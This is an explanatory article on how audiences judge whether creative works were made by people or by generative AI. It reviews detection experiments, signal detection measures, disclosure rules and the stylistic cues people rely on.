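# Mistaken beliefs about AI authorship and trust in creative work

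## Who made a work and who people think made it

An authorship belief is an audience's belief, true or false, about who or what made a work. Such beliefs used to matter mostly in cases of forgery and ghostwriting, but they now matter for ordinary stories, songs and pictures because people often cannot tell work made by generative AI (software that produces text, images or music on request) from work made by a person.

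Two people read a short story written entirely by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. One has been told that a poet wrote it, the other that ChatGPT did. If they disagree about the story, that may only be taste. But if a researcher gives the story to thousands of readers and randomly chooses which author each is told, differences in taste even out between the groups, and any remaining gap comes from the belief. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, from three American business schools, ran sixteen experiments on roughly this plan with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Michigan Ross, part of Berg's university.

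In an experiment like this, the researchers tell readers who made the work. Elsewhere, people judge for themselves from the work, the creator's reputation or what others say, and they can mistake AI work for human work or human work for AI work.

### Four combinations of maker and belief

| | Audience believes AI made it | Audience believes a person made it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI made it** | Hit | Miss |
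| **A person made it** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

A miss occurs when someone judges an AI-made work to be human-made. One example is the reader who credits the poet with ChatGPT's story, though only because the researcher lied. Fortune (2026) describes another, the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose streams took off in 2025 while its creators distributed AI-generated photographs of musicians who did not exist. Listeners who thought the band was real were deceived, and may or may not mind. Honest competitors also lose, usually without knowing it. If an AI-made work wins a prize by passing as human-made, the human runner-up loses the prize even if nobody ever discovers why. On streaming services, the loss is shared among more people. Spotify warns that mass uploads and similar tactics, which AI tools make easier, can dilute the royalty pool from which it pays everyone else.

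A false alarm occurs when someone judges a human-made work to be AI-made. The creator bears most of the harm. The writer or illustrator loses credit for their labour, may lose the sale, and has to prove that they made the work themselves, which is difficult. The reader also loses a little by dismissing a work they might have enjoyed.

A hit is a correct judgment that an AI-made work is AI-made, so nobody is deceived. Any harm falls on the person who used the AI, through an AI penalty, which is the drop in the rating of a work or its creator caused by the belief that AI was used. Whether the penalty is fair depends a good deal on whether the person hid the AI use or disclosed it, since someone who discloses it may receive a penalty that a competitor who stays quiet avoids. Correct acceptance, which is judging a human-made work to be human-made, harms no one.

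Researchers turn these combinations into rates. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, a 2026 study of how people identify their online conversation partners, gives the usual definitions. The hit rate is the share of AI targets judged to be AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human targets judged to be AI. Participants could also answer "not sure", an option that the table above omits and that real audiences often use.

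A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. Someone who calls everything AI has a hit rate of 100%, and a false-alarm rate of 100% as well. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of work on radar, deals with this by computing two numbers:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. d′ measures how well a person tells AI works from human ones. The criterion, c, measures how readily the person answers "AI", with negative values meaning more readily and positive values less. If one reader labels 80% of AI works as AI (the hit rate) and 40% of human works as AI (the false-alarm rate), and another has rates of 60% and 20%, both have a d′ of about 1.1. With equal numbers of human and AI works, both are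 also right 70% of the time. But c is about −0.3 for the first reader and +0.3 for the second, and the first wrongly labels twice as many human works as AI.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session that taught people to recognise AI images using 50 AI-generated pictures and only 7 real ones. Because of this imbalance, the session might simply have taught people to say "AI" more often. To check, the researchers computed d′, which measures how well people tell AI images from real ones, and c, which measures their bias toward one answer.

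The base rate is the share of works in a given setting that really are AI-made. As *Represented but misread* (2026) points out, it does not affect hit and false-alarm rates, since the first is computed only on AI works and the second only on human works, but it does affect how many people are harmed. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 20% wrongly suspects 18 entrants in a competition with 90 human entries and 10 AI ones, and 2 entrants if the proportions are reversed. The base rate should also affect the judgement. In *Represented but misread*, the researchers told the language models acting as judges in some runs that 20% of the texts came from AI and in others that 80% did. The starting odds are sixteen times higher in the second case, at four to one instead of one to four, and an ideal judge would raise its odds for every text by the same factor.

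### How much AI makes a work "AI-made"

Many works have no single maker, because writers can bring AI in at any stage, from planning and gathering information to drafting and review. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported on a survey of writing professionals in which most fell between working without AI and leaving the writing to it. Of the respondents, 61% used AI tools, chiefly for search and less often for titles, brainstorming or synonyms. The survey also found that 63% had AI generate text that they then edited (presumably 63% of the AI users, since the figure exceeds 61%), and that only 7% used it to generate text for publication.

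In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) describe this middle ground with four properties. Replaceability is how far the writer could have produced the text without AI. Effortfulness is how much work the writer put in, intentionality is how deliberately the writer steered the AI, and directness is how much of the AI's output went straight into the final text. These properties can vary independently, so a writer may spend weeks steering a chatbot and then paste in everything it produced, which combines high effort with high directness.

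In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) calls the statement that an author used AI "often true but weak". It could refer to a grammar check or to an argument that AI supplied. Xexéo doubts that any single scale would be more informative, because a passage may be AI-generated but thoroughly reviewed, or may take its central idea from AI without copying a sentence from it.

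Shops and professional bodies still have to decide which works count as AI-generated. The *Content Guidelines* for Amazon KDP, Amazon's self-publishing service, count text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", and require authors to report it to Amazon. If the author wrote the text and used AI to refine it, or used AI only to brainstorm, the book is AI-assisted and need not be reported. An author must therefore report a machine draft even after rewriting most of it, but can take a whole plot from a chatbot without reporting it if they write every sentence themselves.

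The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation that certifies books as "Human Authored", had the same difficulty. It removed the words "brainstorming" and "outlining" from its definition because people could stretch them to cover detailed outlines that replace human creativity. The definition now requires humans to have written the text, except for a very small amount that AI may generate or modify, for instance through a spelling checker. People even disagree about editing, which Amazon treats only as assistance. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, about 8% of novelists said they used AI to edit text written without it, while many considered editing deeply creative and did not want AI involved.

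Whether a suspicion of AI authorship is correct can depend on which definition of AI authorship is used. If a person wrote a novel from an AI-generated plot, a reader who says "AI wrote this" is wrong by Amazon's definition, but many other readers would consider the claim nearly right.

A work can raise more than one question of authorship. Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge in August 2026 for profiles that do not represent an actual human. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the badge is about the artist's public identity, "not about how the music was made." A real singer may use AI instrumentation throughout, and people could in principle play the music released under an invented singer's name. Spotify uses credits to show how the music was made, and these can specify AI vocals, instrumentation or post-production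 separately.

### The work, the creator and the market

A belief about authorship can affect both the rating of a work (how good, creative or enjoyable people find it) and trust in its creator (people's willingness to rely on that person's word and future work). Public argument tends to treat these as the same thing, but one can change without the other. A reader who learns that ChatGPT wrote a friend's story may still think the story is good but stop believing the friend. Another reader may think less of a story because its author openly used AI, yet trust the author more for saying so. Trust may therefore depend on whether people learned of the AI use through disclosure (the creator's own statement) or exposure (someone else's revelation), though the rating need not.

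Confidence in a whole market or prize is a separate matter because it extends to works and creators the audience has never encountered. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of online communities where people commission drawings from artists, describes buyers who pay for the artist's effort and skill as well as the finished picture. How much extra they will pay for human work depends on whether they can trust that a human did it. Buyers who cannot check may well discount every artist's claim, including the honest ones, even if no artist has been caught or accused. Readers may similarly stop taking a literary prize's shortlist as a sign of human achievement.

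Ratings of a work, trust in a person and confidence in a market also require different evidence. Participants can rate a work in a few minutes. To measure trust, researchers have to ask questions about a person or, better, record how people deal with that person afterwards. Confidence in a market would show up in prices, subscriptions and the number of people who enter.

### What the experiments can isolate

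In a guessing experiment, participants see works without being told who made them and say which are human and which are AI. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, did this with reworded Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Online workers saw a human and an AI version side by side, marked only "1" and "2", and guessed which one a human had written. The results describe how well these people could separate these texts, and may not carry over to newer models. The task also differs from reading a single story in a magazine, because participants knew that exactly one of the two texts was human. The experiment therefore could not measure a general readiness to suspect AI.

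Guessing experiments are also poor evidence of how beliefs affect ratings. If people give low ratings to stories they think AI wrote, the belief may have lowered the ratings, or they may have guessed that AI wrote the stories because they disliked them.

To settle that, researchers have to control what people believe about who made a work. The simplest way is to compare ratings from people who aren't told who made it with ratings from people who see a truthful label. This comes close to what a disclosure rule would do, and the label can give more detail than whether AI was used. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) distinguished AI help with editing from AI help with generating content. But when labels are always truthful, "AI-generated" appears only on AI work, so a lower rating could reflect prejudice, or the label could have led readers to look for real faults they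 would otherwise have missed.

Readers who aren't told who wrote a text may still have a belief about it. Zhu and colleagues asked their blind participants to guess which text was human-written before stating a preference, so those preferences came from people already thinking about machines. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, were more careful and kept every mention of AI out of the blind condition.

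Haverals and Martin's experiment also shows how swapped labels work. In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial anecdote in ninety-nine ways. Haverals and Martin took thirty of these in English translation and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. They then asked 556 people which passage in a pair better matched the intended style. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and the rest saw reversed labels that credited GPT-4's passage to Queneau and his to GPT-4. Each person saw only one of these arrangements, since anyone who saw the same passages under both sets of labels would have noticed the swap.

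The measure is the share of people who choose the AI passage when the labels are reversed minus the share who choose it when the labels are correct. The passages are identical in both conditions, so the labels account for the difference. That difference includes both what the AI passage loses under its true label and what it gains under the false one. The blind condition is needed to separate the two effects.

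The label "Human-written, by Queneau" names a celebrated author, so some participants may have been deferring to Queneau's reputation rather than favoring human writing in general. Haverals and Martin saw this problem and repeated the test with plainer labels, but only with AI models as judges, so the question remains open for human participants. A choice between two passages also shows only which one people prefer, and they might find both dull. Participants judged short passages, relied on a researcher's word about who wrote them, and would never deal with the creators again. This kind of design therefore measures how people rate the work, and other methods are needed to measure trust in creators and in markets.

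## How well people tell human work from machine work

In most recent experiments, people did little better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI had made something, though some people do far better. An average score also does not measure how often people wrongly suspect human creators of using AI, the error that most harms honest writers and illustrators.

### What the reviews found

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that reported how often people correctly told human work from machine work. Ramos searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and got 22,541 records. He or she screened the 1,200 most relevant, stopping when a hundred in a row had yielded nothing suitable. In 17 of the 30 studies, with 2,285 participants in all, the researchers saw no good evidence that people beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, the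 researchers concluded that people did beat chance. In the other seven, they drew no firm conclusion either way.

Ramos also calculated a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for each of 34 accuracy figures (four studies supplied two). Eight intervals lay wholly above 50%: all three for voices, three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text. In one of those two text studies, 576 Hungarian readers were right 66% of the time about who had written a set of narratives. In the other, people conversed with virtual avatars. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, against 52% for those who had no warning. Being alert to AI may therefore matter as much as skill at recognising it, though the study had only 21 participants.

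The count of eight probably makes people look worse than they are, because Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, however many works each judge saw. In one study, two expert poets both picked out the AI poem. In another, two raters correctly identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written personal statements for a physical therapy course. Both intervals still include 50% because each study had only two judges. The lowest figure in the review comes from twenty university instructors, who recognised only 28% of machine translations into Arabic. Without knowing how often they mistook human translations for machine ones, nobody can tell whether they did worse than chance or answered "human" most of the time.

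Only a few of the thirty studies concern creative work. Most of the texts were practical, such as application essays, research papers and restaurant reviews, and no study used music.

An older synthesis, *As good as chance*, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It covers deepfakes, meaning AI-generated material meant to pass as real. The searches ended in October 2024, so the models tested are all at least two years old.

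| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All media | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, which explains the title. But the interval for audio, based on only eight results, is so wide that listeners could be very good or quite bad at the task. In the same analysis, the chance of detecting a deepfake was only 39%. People who usually answer "real" can be right more than half the time overall and still catch fewer than half the fakes, because they are right about most of the genuine material.

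Microsoft ran a much larger test as an online game, the Real or Not Quiz. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analyses about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players. The players were right 62% of the time, which is clearly better than chance with so many judgements. They did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes.

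### Why accuracy hides false alarms

When a test contains equal numbers of human and AI works, accuracy depends only on the difference between the hit rate (AI works correctly labeled AI) and the false-alarm rate (human works wrongly labeled AI). The false-alarm rate can be calculated from sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) together, but not from accuracy alone.

Suppose one reader has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, with z-values of 0.253 and −0.524. The difference between the z-values, d′, is about 0.78, and minus half their sum, c, is about +0.14, a slight lean towards "human". A second reader has rates of 0.75 and 0.46, with z-values of 0.674 and −0.100. This reader's d′ is also about 0.78, but c is about −0.29, a lean towards "AI". Both readers score about 65% on a balanced test, but among 100 human authors the first would wrongly suspect 30 and the second 46.

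A figure for one kind of error can mislead as badly as an average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. This miss rate doesn't show how often the same people took a human for a machine. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* reports both kinds of error for a very small sample. Raters who gave a definite verdict called 13 of 18 human texts AI and 10 of 13 wholly AI texts human. The first figure alone would suggest extreme suspicion, but only 16 of their 31 verdicts were "AI", so these raters had no general lean.

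Some researchers report separate recognition rates for AI and human work. One study in Ramos's review asked 63 university lecturers about excerpts in the style of German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones, a little better than chance. A lecturer who judged at that rate would suspect more than a third of honest students of using AI.

### Poems, songs and pictures

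Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested whether people could tell human poems from those of ChatGPT 3.5, a model that was already old when the study appeared. They used the first five poems the model produced in the style of each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. Each of 1,634 participants read five real poems by one poet and five imitations. Participants were right 46.6% of the time. Because half the poems were real, this means they called the real poems "AI" about seven percentage points more often than the imitations, and d′ was below zero.

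Random guessing would not produce that result in a sample of this size. Participants must have noticed some real difference between the poems but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and Porter and Machery suggest that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the imitations in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If he is right, the experiment is mainly evidence about people who seldom read poems. The two expert poets in Ramos's review had no such trouble, though two people judging one AI poem is very little evidence.

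In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs. One song in each pair came from Suno, which generates songs from written requests, and Suno users had shared it on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. The other was by an independent artist and predated all such services. The analysis covered 308 listeners. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners who picked one as the AI song were right 53% of the time, no better than chance. They were right 66% of the time when the two songs sounded alike, and 75% when the similar songs also had lyrics. Comparing similar songs presumably makes small flaws easier to hear, but someone who hears a single song on a streaming service can't make that comparison.

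Those percentages exclude answers in which listeners did not pick one song. In 20% of answers, listeners said that both songs were AI, in 16% that neither was, and in 7% that they could not tell. With these answers included, listeners identified roughly 54% of the AI songs and 43% of the human songs as AI. Listeners did better if they had played an instrument for more than ten years or knew about AI music services. People did somewhat better in *MuSpike* (2025), at 67%, but that study used music from spiking neural networks, which are research models that imitate how nerve cells fire. Participants also rated that music below human music throughout, so the test was probably easier.

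The best evidence on illustration comes from *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 280 works by human artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour, and made 350 matching images with five generators of that period, including Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. Each participant judged twenty images. The 177 online workers were right 59% of the time, compared with 75% for the 3,803 professional artists who volunteered and 83% for the 13 professional artists with a record of spotting AI images.

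The experts were better than the other professionals at catching AI images but only slightly better at recognising human work. They missed 15% of AI images, against 25%, and mistook human work for AI 21% of the time, against 24%. Many experts were frustrated to learn that they had misjudged human work, and explained that they had taken artists' small slips for signs of AI. Detection also varied by generator, with professionals recognising 84% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL but only 62% of those from Midjourney v6.

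Results for photographs differ widely. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) found that people recognised 67% of real photographs and mistook 44% of Midjourney V5 images for real ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, used newer generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, but their 1,664 participants were right 85% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also used a recent generator, Midjourney v7, and pictures of men and women, but the 165 participants were right only 54% of the time.

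Image selection probably explains much of the gap between the last two results. Pavão ran each request several times and kept the most realistic image, to test people on hard cases. Someone who passes off AI work as their own can do the same, so the 54% may be closer to what happens in a real dispute. Even within Pavão's set, accuracy ranged from 26% on one image to 87% on another, so how well people recognise AI photographs depends heavily on which photographs they are shown.

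The table gives both rates for these picture studies, with d′ and c calculated from them. The separate rates for the portraits come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which appears to reanalyse the same judgements.

| Judges and images | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Midjourney V5 (*Seeing is not always believing*) | 56% | 33% | 0.58 | +0.15 |
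| Art, online workers (Ha and colleagues) | 59% | 41% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Art, professional artists (Ha and colleagues) | 75% | 24% | 1.38 | +0.03 |
| Art, expert artists (Ha and colleagues) | 85% | 21% | 1.87 | −0.12 |
| Hard photographs, Midjourney v7 (Pavão) | 52% | 44% | 0.19 | +0.05 |
| Portraits, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 (Kim and Kim) | 85% | 14% | 2.09 | +0.02 |

### Leaning towards "human" or towards "AI"

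Participants in these picture tests knew they were looking for AI, and they showed little bias toward answering "human" or "AI". People seem more likely to assume a person made the work when they are asked about other things besides authorship.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, showed 785 people thirty posts each, including news items and social media posts. After each post, they asked participants about their emotions, whether they believed it, whether they would share it, and whether a computer had made it. The AI posts used text from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and pictures from Stable Diffusion. Participants tended to answer "human", especially for social media posts. Their average d′ was 1.64, which Shen and colleagues describe as slightly better than random guessing. This understates their accuracy, since an unbiased judge with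 that score would be right about 79% of the time on a balanced test. The d′ was 2.83 for social media posts that combined text and pictures, often because the text did not match the picture. For social media text alone it was 0.87, equivalent to about 67% correct.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) also found that people lean towards answering "human". The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small Google model, refine LinkedIn posts from before 2020. The 214 participants first rated the posts without any mention of AI, then said whether they thought a human had written each one unaided. They were right 49% of the time and assumed a human when unsure. AI had altered three of the four posts that each person saw, so always answering "human" would have scored 25% and always answering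 "AI" 75%. If the 49% is an average over all the posts, it reflects the lean towards "human" as well as a lack of skill. More detailed instructions to the model made its changes easier to spot, even when they included a request not to sound like AI.

Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum for discussing whether photographs, videos and artworks are real or AI-generated, lean the other way, toward answering "AI". Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, checked 285 posts whose posters knew the answer. A bot withheld the answer for twelve hours, then scored the forum's collective opinion from the comments. The forum judged 72% of the posts correctly. It called 55 of the 166 real items AI, a false-alarm rate of 33%, and missed 24 of the 119 AI items, or 20%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −0.2.

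The forum also grew more suspicious over the year that Elmas studied, from May 2025 to April 2026. The odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. Members got better at catching AI items at a similar pace, though that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not change significantly and did not reveal the growing suspicion of real items.

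Both leans could come from the base rate people have in mind. Someone who expects most doubtful images to be AI should answer "AI" more readily, and members of a forum about doubtful images have reason to expect it. This is only a plausible guess, because just one of the studies above, the small one with avatars, varied what people expected. Tiredness might also play a part. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that people who judged news texts drifted towards "fake" after about thirty items. But its 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants average about two each, which contradicts its stated minimum of five, so the drift deserves little weight.

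### Readers and groups that do better

Ordinary readers have for years been poor at telling human text from AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people rated whether a human or an AI had probably written each news text, and the ratings for human and AI texts were almost identical.

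The clearest exception is a small group of people who often write with AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first gave sixty English non-fiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o, to five freelancers. Four rarely used language models or never used them for writing, and they labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI. The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with a background similar to the fifth's, who all did well too. Together, the five heavy users identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI, without training or feedback.

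These five then judged 240 more articles, including some by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. The researchers had AI paraphrase some of the articles or make them sound more human. The five's majority vote was wrong about one article out of 300, mistaking an AI article for a human one. It labeled none of the 150 human articles as AI, so a true false-alarm rate above about 2% is unlikely for articles of this kind.

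Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One wrongly suspected 30% of the human articles in the batch with Claude, a model they had never used. Another, who took informality as a sign of a human writer, caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of those it had revised to sound human. The other four experts outvoted this person, so the group's result stayed accurate. An editor who relies on a single experienced colleague has no other votes to correct such mistakes.

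Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Represented but misread*, in which people judged short German chat messages written by students, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They reached an AUC of .82, meaning that a randomly chosen AI message seemed more AI-like to them than a randomly chosen human one 82% of the time. That is far above chance, and the AI messages included some that the models had revised after students pointed out what still sounded artificial. But casual chat between friends may be unusually hard to imitate, and the result is weak evidence about novels or essays.

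Experience with AI text helps people recognise it more reliably than expertise in the subject does. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical and humanities experts could both identify ChatGPT's essays when they saw them alongside human-written ones. But spine surgeons in Ramos's review could not recognise AI-written applications to their own programmes. Experience with AI may help less with pictures than with text. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites two image studies in which it made no statistically significant difference.

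Voting helps most when people make different mistakes, because it does little to correct a bias they share. On r/RealOrAI, single comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. Where three people gave reasons, the majority was right on only 9 of 20 posts, and 9 of its 11 mistakes were calling a real item AI. Where four or more people gave reasons, the majority was right 85% of the time, though on just 27 posts. Forum members also read each other's comments, so their votes are not independent, but this lets one person who finds where a picture came from settle the matter for everyone.

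### Confidence and training

Confidence is often a poor sign of accuracy. In Russell and colleagues' study, the four freelancers who could barely tell the articles apart rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, while the heavy users, who were nearly always right, gave 4.4. In the poetry experiment, people who felt more confident were slightly more likely to be wrong. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* lists studies of faces, videos, artworks, poems and other texts in which people felt very certain but performed near chance.

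Confidence predicted accuracy better in Kim and Kim's portrait test. Participants who said they were good at detecting AI tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.4 on phones and 0.27 on computers. Many people could see differences in these portraits, and they may have known when they saw one. Accuracy also fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year on phones, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Older participants were also less confident, which statistically accounted for part of the decline. On computers, accuracy fell less than half as steeply with age.

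Some kinds of training can help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), people who were told straight after each answer whether it was correct became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better. Many had started with wrong ideas about AI text, such as expecting it to be stiff. Earlier attempts at training with text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, had raised accuracy only to about 55%. For pictures, one study cited in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* found that written checklists without examples made no significant difference.

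Training may also simply make people more suspicious. In another study cited there, lessons on computer-generated faces raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5 points. The lopsided session for American intelligence analysts seemed likely to do the same. Thirty-two analysts judged forty images before the half-hour lesson and forty others after it. The researchers swapped the sets for half the group so that an easier second set would not look like improvement.

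Accuracy rose 9 points from 72%, and most of the gain came from real photographs, where it rose 14 points. The analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes after a lesson that consisted almost entirely of fakes, possibly because the lesson had warned them against relying too heavily on any single clue. With so few analysts, the estimate is rough, and the gain on real photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 points. The second test came straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

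## What makes people suspect a machine, and whom they suspect

People who cannot tell AI writing from human writing still tend to suspect the same texts. In the six experiments mentioned earlier, from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), participants did little better than chance at judging dating, job and hospitality profiles, but they agreed with each other slightly more often than if they had been guessing at random. They must therefore have shared some ideas about what AI writing looks like, even though those ideas didn't help them.

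To identify these ideas, the researchers measured features of the profiles. They then worked out which features made participants more likely to suspect AI, and which were actually more common in the AI profiles.

| Feature of the profile | Participants' suspicion of AI | Actual chance that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
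| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words, rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First person, family topics | Lower | No significant difference |

Participants combined useful evidence with bad evidence. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group whether the profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A simple rule that used only the answers about nonsense and repetition correctly told AI profiles from human ones 58.8% of the time, while participants who guessed the author directly were right 51.7% of the time. The researchers then trained software on the participants' guesses and used it to pick AI profiles that were likely to seem human. Participants judged 66% of these to be written by humans, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

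The AI profiles came from models of GPT-3's generation. Current models seldom write nonsense, so the best cues in the table have probably lost much of their value. But AI text still differs from human text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of wholly AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Most people evidently miss these differences or look for the wrong ones.

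### Stock phrases and "not X but Y"

One of the best-known supposed signs of AI writing is a sentence that rejects one description before offering another. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted several versions of this pattern in research papers on language technology. They compared 4,744 papers from 2019, before AI writing tools were common, with 1,821 from 2026. They also had AI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones.

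| Writer | "Rather than", per 1,000 words | "X, not Y", per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2019 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Researchers, 2026 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, from 2019 titles | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from 2019 titles | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, from 2019 titles | 1.98 | 1.23 |

How strongly the phrase "rather than" suggests machine authorship depends on the model and the year. GPT-6 Sol used it about fifteen times as often as researchers did in 2019, but only twice as often as researchers did in 2026. When Opus 5.5 wrote from 2026 titles, it used the phrase no more often than the researchers had. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, didn't use it unusually often.

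In research papers, the exact pattern "not X but Y" rose only from 0.10 to 0.13 per 1,000 words, and the notorious "it's not X, it's Y" was too rare to measure. Both may be more common elsewhere. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study that compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 AI articles on matching topics. Similar corrective phrasing was about twelve times as frequent in the articles by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as in the human ones. Neither study covers fiction, the subject of many public accusations.

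The sevenfold rise in researchers' use of "rather than" might mean that people have picked up AI phrasing from what they read. It might also mean that AI wrote or polished many of the 2026 papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that it did, though they can't tell how much of any one paper came from a model. To show that people are imitating AI, someone would have to measure writing or speech produced without AI help. A reader who treats the phrase as proof of AI use will suspect people who imitate AI as well as those who use it.

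How a writer uses the pattern may be more revealing than how often it appears. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" and found that the context gave a reason to reject the first alternative in 64% of human uses and 46% of uses by AI models. The human figure comes from only 33 examples, and the gap is too small to identify the author of a single sentence. Readers also disagree about which uses are bad. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, two experienced reviewers labelled sentences containing "rather than" without knowing their source. Each found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones, but they seldom picked the same sentences.

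Lists of suspicious words go out of date. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe earlier research in which some words associated with ChatGPT became less common in scientific papers after people identified them, while others kept spreading. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) mentions Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI systems that removes the features listed in Wikipedia's guide to AI writing. Someone who wants to hide AI use can run it in seconds, but an honest writer who likes the phrases in that guide has no reason to.

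### Punctuation, polish and tone

The long dash is probably the most famous cue, but the evidence for it is thin. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human texts had more brackets, while AI-modified texts had more commas and "possibly dashes". Even a firm difference in averages would be weak evidence about any one author. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*, an essay on the Commonwealth Short Story Prize dispute, counts about 28 dashes in the disputed story's 3,385 words, or roughly eight per 1,000 words. Nobody can answer the essay's question of how many would be too many without knowing how many dashes comparable human stories contain.

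People disagree about whether good or bad grammar suggests AI. Some participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments took errors as a sign of a poor machine, while others took them as a sign of a human. The better evidence favours the second view. Errors were a mild sign of a human author in those experiments, and the heavy AI users in Russell and colleagues' study, who were nearly always right, treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI. But spelling checkers and copy editors also remove errors, so flawless grammar is weak evidence that a published author used AI.

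Generic writing is harder to assess because AI can easily invent detail. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) notes that people often judge by concrete details and examples, which can mislead them. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), people took emotion in health advice as a sign of a human author and were fooled by AI-generated diabetes advice that included such human touches.

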